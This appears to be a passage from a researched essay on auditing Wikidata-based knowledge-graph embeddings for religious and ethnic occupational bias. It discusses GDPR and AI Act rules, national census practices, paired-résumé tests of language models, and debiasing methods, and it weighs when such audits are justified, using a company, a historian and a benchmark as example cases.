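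The ban also covers information that reveals someone's religion or ethnicity only indirectly. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), the head of a Lithuanian organisation that received public money refused to file a declaration of private interests, parts of which would appear online. The declaration included the name of a partner, which is not sensitive in itself but could let readers deduce the declarant's sexual orientation, as Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains. The CJEU therefore treated publishing the name as processing special category data. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* points out that the ruling extends to anything liable to reveal special category data indirectly, including data on ethnic origin and religious belief.

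Under this ruling, the triple (some living person, occupation, rabbi) reveals a religion, so an auditor can't avoid Article 9 by deleting the religion labels and keeping the jobs. Embeddings are probably covered too, since a program can use a living person's vector to score how likely that person is to be a Sorb. Taken literally, the ruling could cover a large part of Wikidata, because surnames, schools and birthplaces can all hint at religion or ethnicity. The courts will presumably have to limit its scope, but it is not clear how.

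The GDPR does not cover the dead, although countries may protect their data under national law, as Denmark does for ten years after death. An auditor could avoid most of the legal trouble by studying only dead people, but she would then be measuring the occupations of earlier generations. She would also have to check whether the data reveal anything about living relatives. If the graph gives Hanka's late father the label "Sorbs" and links him to her, a reader could guess her ethnicity from his entry.

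For a university in the EU, the rules apply differently to each stage of an audit:

| What the auditor does | How the GDPR probably applies |
|---|---|
| Downloads living people's religions and ethnic groups | She needs an exception to Article 9, usually the one for research |
| Trains embeddings on those labels | The same, since each living person gets a vector |
| Puts the embeddings online | She discloses personal data, which is harder to justify than using them herself |
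| Publishes large counts and average scores | The GDPR does not apply if nobody is identifiable |
| Publishes a count of one | Readers may be able to identify the person |

The case in the last row is a real possibility. The 2019 audit lists one Jewish restaurateur and one Catholic "terrorist", and anyone with the same copy of Wikidata could identify them. Statistical offices often suppress counts this small, and an auditor could print "fewer than 5" without losing anything of value.

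These rules may not apply at all to an auditor outside the EU. An American university that downloads Wikidata and counts occupations, for example, is probably not subject to the GDPR, even if the people it counts live in the EU.

### The AI Act's exception for finding bias

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to create a separate permission for bias audits. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. The original act let only providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for selecting job applicants, use special category data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to providers and deployers of any AI system or model.

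For systems that are not high-risk, the bias must be likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The hypothetical fact checker fits this description well because its errors distort the data for the next model. A search panel that merely associates Jews with banking is a less certain case, because the harm is representational and the article does not mention stereotypes.

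The processing must be strictly necessary. The auditor has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice, and record her reasons. This could rule out some of the methods in use. Association scores from TransE, as Fisher and colleagues use it, are the same for everyone, so it is hard to see why an auditor would need to nudge the embeddings of millions of real people.

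To measure the effect of a label, she could also add 100 invented Muslims and 100 invented Catholics to the graph, give the two sets identical facts apart from religion, and retrain the model. If it then ranked "economist" lower for the Muslims, the label would be the likely cause. But the test would not show how often the model is wrong about real Muslims, whose entries are messier. For that she needs data on real people, and Article 4a might then help her.

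It also requires her to limit reuse of the data, control and document access to them, keep them from other parties, and delete them once she has corrected the bias or their retention period has ended, whichever comes first. These rules protect Hanka but make the audit hard for an outsider to repeat. They are also odd for data from Wikidata, because the auditor would have to restrict access to, and eventually delete, her copy of a label that remains on a public website.

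Most academic audits fall outside Article 4a because it covers providers and deployers, not independent researchers, and the AI Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. A university researcher who trains her own embeddings must therefore rely on the GDPR's research exception. She can still quote the new regulation's statement that finding and correcting bias is "a substantial public interest" to explain why her work matters. A search company that audits its own panel could more easily use Article 4a directly.

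But the extended permission does not require the company to check its data for bias. Only providers of high-risk systems must do so, and a program that fills gaps in an encyclopaedia would not normally be high-risk. A company that chooses to check must justify and document every use of a sensitive label, which discourages checking because the company can avoid the extra paperwork by not doing it. Without these safeguards, though, a company could collect data on religion and ethnicity for other purposes and claim to be auditing for bias.

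The data protection authorities worried about such abuse. In a joint opinion of January 2026, they asked that the wider permission cover only sufficiently serious risks of bias and that the test of strict necessity remain. According to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*, the European Commission's proposal had weakened that test, and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, restored it.

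### The proposal to amend the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission made a separate proposal, not yet law, to amend the GDPR so that data one party could link to a person would not automatically count as personal for everyone else. The data protection authorities objected, partly because of its effect on records that use codes in place of names. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

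White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council agreed its own position on 21 October 2026 and kept the existing definition. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament also has a position, which Rudl expects in February.

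The change in definition would have made little difference to Wikidata, where the data are attached to names. The Commission's proposed exception for AI developers matters more. According to a Council of the EU paper, it would let them process some special category data, but only if they do not aim to process such data and some remain anyway. A company that trains a model on all of Wikidata, including people's religions, might be able to use this exception, but an auditor studying those religions could not, because she aims to process that data.

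Campaigners think the Council has conceded far too much to developers. The Austrian privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, argues in *AI* (2026) that companies could use almost any personal data "in the context of AI" without asking. Its criticism mainly concerns the general grounds for using personal data, so it does not imply that the ban on using special category data would disappear.

### Countries that count and countries that don't

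National traditions differ more than the GDPR's text suggests. France's data protection law of 1978 banned computer records of people's racial origins or religious opinions without their express consent. In 2007 the country's Constitutional Council considered a bill that would have made it easier to use such data to study discrimination. It ruled that studies may use objective facts such as a person's name, birthplace or former nationality, but may not rest on ethnic origin or race. The constitution guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion.

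An audit that sorts people by Wikidata's ethnicity labels would therefore be much harder to defend in France than one that sorts them by birthplace. But the ban on ethnic statistics is not total. Official surveys have asked people about their religion and their parents' countries of birth, and in its commentary on the ruling, the Constitutional Council left room for asking people which group they feel they belong to. Researchers can also measure discrimination without any list of real people, by sending employers invented applications that differ only in whether the applicant seems Muslim or Catholic and counting the replies.

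The Netherlands removed religion from its census and population register shortly after the Second World War. By contrast, the British census asks about ethnic group and, as an optional question, religion, and the American census has asked about race since 1790. Seltzer and Anderson observe that advocates for some vulnerable groups in both countries are among the strongest supporters of detailed questions, because the figures help them demand remedies for past discrimination and show that the groups exist.

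A census is a more defensible source than Wikidata because people usually answer for themselves or their household, the law protects their answers, and the statistics office publishes totals without names. Someone can consistently approve of the British census and object to Hanka's public label. They might also want British auditors to compare their results with the census.

Germany fits neither model neatly, because its census doesn't ask about ethnicity but the state records membership of the main churches to collect church tax. If Hanka is a registered Lutheran, her tax office has a record of that, but not of her being a Sorb. An auditor could use official totals to check how well Wikidata covers German Lutherans, but could not do the same for Sorbs, or for most German Muslims, whose communities do not collect the tax.

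## When is the measurement justified, and under what conditions?

A search company might try to treat everyone alike by deleting all religion and ethnicity labels from its copy of Wikidata before training a model. Hanka Brusk's entry would no longer list her as a Sorb or a Lutheran, but it would still include her surname, her birthplace and the Sorbian-language school she attended. If the model has learned to rank people from that school lower as economists, it will rank Hanka lower too. The engineers will not notice, because they have deleted the labels they would need to compare Sorbs with anyone else.

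This argument from blindness is the main reason to measure associations at all. In their 2020 paper, Fisher and colleagues tested its premise on a small extract from Freebase. They deleted everyone's religion, ethnic group, gender and nationality, trained embeddings on the remaining facts, and then trained a second program to guess the deleted facts from the embeddings. The table gives the share of correct guesses:

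| | Always guessing the most common group | Labels deleted | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 29% | 40% | 55% |
| Ethnic group | 14% | 42% | 53% |

Deleting the labels removed a little over half of the program's advantage for religion, and less than a third of it for ethnicity.

Language models can make similar guesses from text. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, generated résumés without names for jobs in Singapore and added languages, hobbies and volunteering that people there associate with particular ethnic groups, such as helping at a mosque. The models identified the intended group almost perfectly, mainly from the languages. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave every applicant the same language, English, and nine models still recognised the intended background in about 76% of cases. When the hints were faint, their success rates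 ranged from 9% to 69%.

Deleting labels therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment, and someone has to compare groups to check for it. But both experiments used invented applicants, so the argument from blindness shows that auditors need the categories, not that they need to know the religion of real people.

### The case for restraint

Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or close to it, most of them at technology companies. Nearly all said that a lack of demographic data was a serious obstacle. They usually had data on age and gender but seldom on race, and one recalled colleagues asking "Where's race?" at every assessment.

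Getting the data did not always help. Some interviewees had shown that a product worked badly for a group, but the policy team then asked why they were testing for that when the company had no policy on it. A substantial minority had shelved work on groups they considered important. Companies also feared that a bias they had found but not fixed could be used against them in court.

An audit that nobody acts on has all the costs of handling people's religions and none of the benefits. One healthcare organisation in the study did better. Its model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis for people who spoke English as a second language, and staff traced part of the problem to a lack of information about the infection in Spanish. They could fix that without changing the model. Andrus and colleagues advise organisations to settle on a clear goal, and on how to give the relevant teams the power to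 reach it, before they collect anything. (They found many interviewees through their own contacts, and 80% worked in the United States, so the study shows how audits come to nothing but not how often.)

Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that collecting more data can do harm. Institutions already watch disadvantaged communities closely, and an audit can give them another reason to do so. Data can also be reused for a new purpose. The US government developed a tool called PATTERN to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation, but in March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it in deciding who could move to home confinement during the pandemic. A company that holds the data can also choose its own definition of fairness, then adjust its system until it meets that definition.

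They also warn against looking for differences in what groups do instead of in how others treat them, because this encourages people to blame a group for its own disadvantage. Listing typical Sorbian jobs carries that risk, but reporting a fact checker's error rates for Sorbs and Frisians does not, because the rates describe the checker.

The surveillance objection is weaker against an auditor who counts labels already in Wikidata than against a company that asks its customers for their religion. It regains its force if the auditor guesses missing labels from surnames, or if demand for audits leads volunteers to label more living people. The objection about wrong labels applies in full, since the auditor can't ask 1,588 people whether they consider themselves Jewish.

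Andrus and Villeneuve disagree with supporters of measurement largely about the conditions under which it is justified, since they do not rule it out. To judge a particular audit, we can ask what decision its result would inform, who bears the risk, and whether a less intrusive test would do.

### Test the graph or the finished system?

Testing the finished system is often less intrusive, and the finished system is also what affects people. Research on word embeddings suggests that bias inside an embedding is a poor guide to bias in use. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared a standard association test with the errors of programs built on the same embeddings, in English and Spanish. The two usually did not correlate. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated an experiment on gender that had found a strong correlation, but measured the internal bias on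 a different dataset from the one used for the task. The correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025, so one measure accounted for 2.5% of the variation in the other).

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), which used matching sets of words in both tests, did find the internal measures trustworthy in some settings. But an auditor can't tell in advance whether her setting is one of them. All this research also concerns words, so it is only indirect evidence about knowledge graphs.

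Auditors usually test a finished system by giving it two applications that differ in one detail. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models about 24,000 pairs of invented applicants, identical except for names typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended applicants with White names for a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured applicants with Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. An auditor who had studied only the kind of text such models learn from would probably have predicted the wrong direction for most of them. Models released since may differ too, which is another reason to test the model in use.

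Evidence about religion and occupation is much thinner. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) describes research on religious bias in language models as scant. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o mini to write profiles of people. The model described 80% of people with names meant to sound White as Jewish and 46% of people with names meant to sound Black as Muslim, both far above the real American shares. Each figure comes from only 50 profiles, and the choice of names may explain much of it.

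*Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) started instead from occupation, asking five models to answer a values survey as people in various jobs. The models gave more secular answers when assigned technical, financial and security jobs. On caste in India, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one study that found that dominant-caste names were shortlisted more often and another, using interview transcripts, that found no significant effect.

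Auditors have suitable designs. In Mohammad and Sheikh's *MIRAGE* (2026), a model rates from 1 to 5 versions of a CV that differ only in a phrase identifying the applicant as Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular. The numbers in the paper's results table are labelled "illustrative placeholders", so it offers a method but not yet any evidence. *HALF* (2025) adds descriptions such as "Arab female software engineer" to the start of anonymised résumés. Neither design requires anyone's actual religion, which is useful because most American employers are not supposed to ask for it, according to the official guidance quoted in *HireWatch* (2026).

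Paired tests can also create a false appearance of bias. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés without allowing ties, minority candidates seemed to succeed only 0.39 times as often as Anglo-Australian ones. The models had mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and the gap disappeared once ties were allowed. When the models scored each résumé separately, any background effect shared across the minority groups was below 0.13 points out of 100.

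Tan and colleagues did allow ties and swapped the order, yet their models favoured the résumés with Chinese and Caucasian male markers. Language may be one reason for the disagreement. A model may favour Mandarin speakers for a Singaporean office job even if the advertisement doesn't ask for Mandarin, and that would still put a Tamil speaker at a disadvantage.

On balance, an auditor should test the finished system first if there is one. Auditing the graph makes sense if the graph is itself the product, or if she has found a gap in the system and wants to know where it comes from.

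### Comparing the uses

The same association score can be valuable for one purpose and useless for another:

| Use | What the result could change | Who suffers if nobody measures | A less intrusive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing biographies | Whether guesses go online unchecked | People whose occupation is missing | Invented people who differ only in religion |
| Checking facts | How readily the checker rejects a statement | People whose true entries it rejects | Error rates by group, with no list of occupations |
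| Search and recommendation | What a panel shows and whom a list includes | People left out, and groups portrayed badly | A review of the panels and lists that users see |
| Hiring tools | Whether an employer uses the tool | Applicants | Paired applications from invented people |
| Grounding a language model in a graph | Whether the model should consult the graph, and for what | People whom the answers describe | The same questions with and without the graph |
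| Studying who gets recorded | Which biographies to write next | People missing from the record | Counts from published reference works |
| A ranked list with no stated use | Nothing yet | Nobody in particular | None, because there is no question to answer |

Measurement matters most in hiring, because people lose jobs. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites research on real recruitment platforms in which people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4 to 19% fewer messages from recruiters. However, an audit of Wikidata is least useful in this setting, because few applicants have an entry and a recruiter's tool may never use the graph. Researchers who cite unfair hiring to justify such an audit should show that some hiring tool depends on the embeddings they tested.

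For language models the link is more direct, since some of them retrieve facts from Wikidata. *On Knowledge in AI* (Kraft, 2025) found that adding knowledge from Wikidata does not make language models immune to bias, although developers who ground a model in a graph to make its answers more accurate often assume that this also makes them less biased. An auditor can ask a chatbot about the careers of Muslim and Catholic scientists with its access to Wikidata turned on, then off. If the answers about Muslims get worse only when access is on, the cause is the graph or the way the chatbot uses it, and counting labels becomes worthwhile.

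### What to do about a finding

An engineer who finds an unwanted association can try to remove the group information from the embeddings. Fisher and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the training. Normally the program adjusts the embeddings to reduce an error F, which is large when false triples score higher than true ones. In the new version it reduces

F + wG

where G measures how well the model can tell people's groups apart, and w sets how much that matters compared with getting facts right.

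To calculate G for religion, the program scores a person against the 30 most common religions and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If there are M religions and the model gives each one a probability p, the penalty is the average of

ln((1/M) / p)

over all M. With only three religions, a model that gives Hanka 80% for Lutheranism and 10% for each of the others has a penalty of 0.51. At 40%, 30% and 30% it is 0.01, and at equal probabilities it is zero. To reduce the penalty, the program moves Hanka's embedding and leaves those of the religions alone, until Lutheranism no longer stands out.

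For approved exceptions such as "nun", the model adds religion back through a separate vector. Fisher and colleagues excepted 1,411 of Wikidata's roughly 12,000 occupations, mostly by searching their descriptions for words such as "religious".

The measured drawbacks were small. On the Freebase extract, each round of training took 89 seconds instead of 68, compared with 533 for an earlier method. Accuracy hardly changed. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the right answer comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on, went from 0.680 to 0.679 on the extract and from 0.493 to 0.495 on Wikidata. These averages cover all kinds of facts, though, so they don't show how many correct occupations the model lost.

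The benefits differed greatly between the two graphs. The table shows how often a second program could still guess a person's group:

| | Most common group | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase extract, religion | 29% | 55% | 29% |
| Freebase extract, ethnic group | 14% | 53% | 17% |
| Wikidata, religion | 38% | 84% | 69% |
| Wikidata, ethnic group | 27% | 81% | 74% |

The method worked almost perfectly on the Freebase extract, but on Wikidata it left most of the information in place. The researchers had chosen w for the extract, and repeating the Wikidata training with a larger value would have taken too much computing. Performance on Wikidata may therefore have dropped little partly because the method removed little there. They also did not report whether the model stopped associating "economist" with Jews, which the engineer would want to know. The method also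 needs people's religions to be labelled in the training data, because otherwise the program can't learn to ignore Hanka's.

Rebalancing the data is difficult. Fisher and colleagues note that nobody can balance the US presidents by gender without adding fictional women or deleting men. Balancing can also overcorrect, as it did with the footballers in an experiment described earlier.

Blocking certain predictions is crude but easy. A company can stop its program from suggesting "terrorist" for anyone. This requires no religion labels and has almost no downside, since a person ought to check such an entry anyway. The company can also stop the program from guessing religions. Blocking works less well for "economist", because it is an ordinary job and often the right answer.

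Volunteers can also add missing biographies, which improves the encyclopaedia regardless of its effect on the model. The work is slow, and the new entries reflect the volunteers' interests.

Sometimes it is best to leave the record unchanged. If a sourced triple correctly identifies someone as a Jewish economist, deleting it would make the encyclopaedia worse. The problem is what a model infers about other people. Keidar and colleagues make a similar point about gender. They would remove it from a system that answers questions about historical figures but keep it in one that helps with medical diagnosis.

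### A company that fills in missing occupations

A company could run a website with a page on everyone in Wikidata. Where someone's occupation is missing, the site would use link prediction and display the best guess. Many of these people are alive, and some have a recorded religion.

An audit would help the company decide whether to display the guessed occupations. The people at risk never asked for a page, and some might be listed as bankers partly because they are Jewish. The company profits from the pages, so it is fair to expect it to pay for the audit.

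The audit should begin with the test described earlier, which uses invented people who differ only in religion. If the guess often changes with religion for ordinary jobs, the engineers already have a reason not to release the feature.

The company must also test the guesses on real entries, by hiding some known occupations and comparing how often the guesses are right in each group. The groups must be large enough to reveal a difference. If the guesses are right for 80% of Catholics and 75% of Muslims, the company needs about 1,090 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. For a gap of ten points, it needs about 290 from each.

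The measurement must also count people correctly. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) audited embeddings of the kind used to match people with jobs, and describes a faulty test that made a trivial difference of 0.0046 look certain. The test compared every man's biography with every woman's and treated the millions of resulting pairs as independent, although each biography appeared in thousands of them. For religion, the audit had only 79 test items.

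If only 60 Sorbs have both labels, the company shouldn't run the test on real Sorbs and should rely on the invented pairs instead. It would be using data on 60 people's ethnicity for a test that could detect only a very large gap, and managers might mistake "no significant difference" for "no difference".

The audit is justified, and without it the company shouldn't display the guesses. The company should decide beforehand what result would stop the release, for example a gap of more than five points, and it should publish the error rates. A simpler option is to send the guesses to editors as leads and display an occupation only when someone finds a source. That prevents most of the harm to individuals. A smaller audit would still be worthwhile, because a program that produces better leads for Catholics than for Muslims will leave Muslims' entries incomplete for longer.

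### A historian who studies a minority's coverage

Now take a historian who wants to know which Sorbs Wikidata leaves out. She starts with a printed biographical dictionary of Sorbs, selects everyone who died before 1950, and looks each person up. With invented numbers, she might find this:

| | In the dictionary | In Wikidata | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| Farmers | 40 | 10 | 25% |

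The dictionary has three clergymen for every farmer, while Wikidata has nine. Someone who knew the Sorbs only from Wikidata would think that clergymen were much more common among them, relative to farmers, than the dictionary suggests.

Volunteers can act on the result by writing the 30 missing entries on farmers. The people studied are long dead, and the historian can check the scholars' reasons for calling each of them a Sorb. She needs the ethnic category because she can't study how well Wikidata covers Sorbs without deciding who counts as one. Embeddings are unnecessary here and would only add a model's quirks to a question about the record.

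Her audit is justified and needs few safeguards. The main danger is treating the dictionary as the truth. A dictionary published in East Germany might have favoured socialists over priests, so she should try a second source if she can find one. She should also record the date of her copy of Wikidata, since volunteers who act on her findings will change the figures the next historian finds.

If she extended the study to living people, she would have to be more careful. She could still publish totals, but she shouldn't copy "Sorbs" into anyone's entry just to complete her spreadsheet.

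### A benchmark that lists each religion's typical jobs

Suppose researchers train embeddings on Wikidata and list the twenty occupations most associated with each of ten religions. They propose the association scores as a benchmark, a standard test on which developers compare their models, and suggest that developers aim for lower scores. Their paper's introduction mentions unfair hiring, but they don't test any hiring tools.

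It is hard to name a decision that the benchmark would improve. A developer could lower the score by weakening the link between "imam" and Islam, which would make the model worse without helping any Muslim find a job. Almost all of the risk falls on believers rather than on the authors and developers, because anyone can now quote a list of typical jobs for a believer's religion. Less intrusive tests are available, including the paired CVs.

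A benchmark can also do more damage than an ordinary paper, because developers run it repeatedly and train their models to do well on it. Kraft studied popular question-answering benchmarks and found that several were skewed towards male, Christian and Western entities. Such a benchmark can hide a model's bias or even reward it. A list of typical jobs drawn from Wikidata's labels would bring Wikidata's skew into every model that developers tuned to it.

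The researchers could reply that nobody knows in advance which associations are harmful, so someone has to look at all of them. That is a good argument for exploring. It justified the 2019 audit better than it would justify a tenth similar paper, because in 2019 nobody knew whether graph embeddings had such associations. But researchers can explore privately, choose the associations that might do harm, check whether those change what a real system does, and publish the ones that do.

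The benchmark is not justified as described. The researchers could fix this by dropping the lists and measuring, across a range of ordinary jobs, how often a system's decision about a person changes when only the person's religion is changed. Developers would then have a score worth improving, and readers would learn nothing about which jobs Muslims or Jews supposedly do.

### Safeguards, and who should have a say

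The company and the historian both know what they will do with the answer, and the authors of the benchmark don't. Most of the safeguards follow from that difference:

- Before seeing any results, the auditor writes down what decision they will inform, what result would change it, and who has the power to make the change.
- She starts with invented people or published reference works, and uses living people's labels only for questions that these can't answer.
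- She checks that each group is large enough to reveal a gap that would matter, and compares a sample of the labels with their sources.
- She keeps her working file from anyone who doesn't need it, within the legal limits described earlier.
- Someone outside the organisation can repeat the test, at least on invented people.

Restricting access has a drawback. In some American financial firms that Andrus and colleagues studied, compliance staff tested models for racial bias, and the engineers never saw data on anyone's race. This made it harder to cheat, but it could leave the engineers with little idea of how their models affected people. A company can reduce the problem by telling engineers which kinds of cases fail, without giving them the race labels.

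The people concerned should also have a say, partly because they know things the auditor doesn't. A Sorb might point out that a particular school reveals someone's ethnicity, or that a job title which looks neutral in English is an insult in Saxony. Andrus and Villeneuve favour data cooperatives, in which people pool their data and decide together how others may use it, and data trusts, in which an independent trustee looks after the data on their behalf. Native American nations that ran their own data collection, for example, have rejected outsiders' rules that defined membership by "blood quantum", the fraction of a person's ancestry that counts as Native.

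Both arrangements work better for data that people have not yet handed over. A cooperative of Sorbs could refuse to give a company its members' details, but it couldn't stop anyone from downloading Wikidata. Members' data can also reveal things about people who never joined. Andrus and Villeneuve add that poorer people may feel more pressure to join if members can earn money, and that companies have little reason to deal with such bodies unless forced to.

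The more basic objection, raised earlier, is that no association or religious leader speaks for a whole group. Drawing a panel at random would address this, but it would require a list of all Sorbs, which does not exist. Saxony and Brandenburg also forbid anyone to check who is a Sorb, a rule that protects Hanka from registration but makes a representative panel impossible.

An unrepresentative panel can still be useful if its powers are modest. An auditor could recruit twelve Sorbs through the Domowina, churches, secular clubs and an open advertisement, and pay them for their time. They could help her choose which harms to test for and comment on the wording before she publishes, but they would have no power to suppress a result. She should print any disagreement and present their advice as the opinion of twelve people, not of all 60,000 Sorbs.
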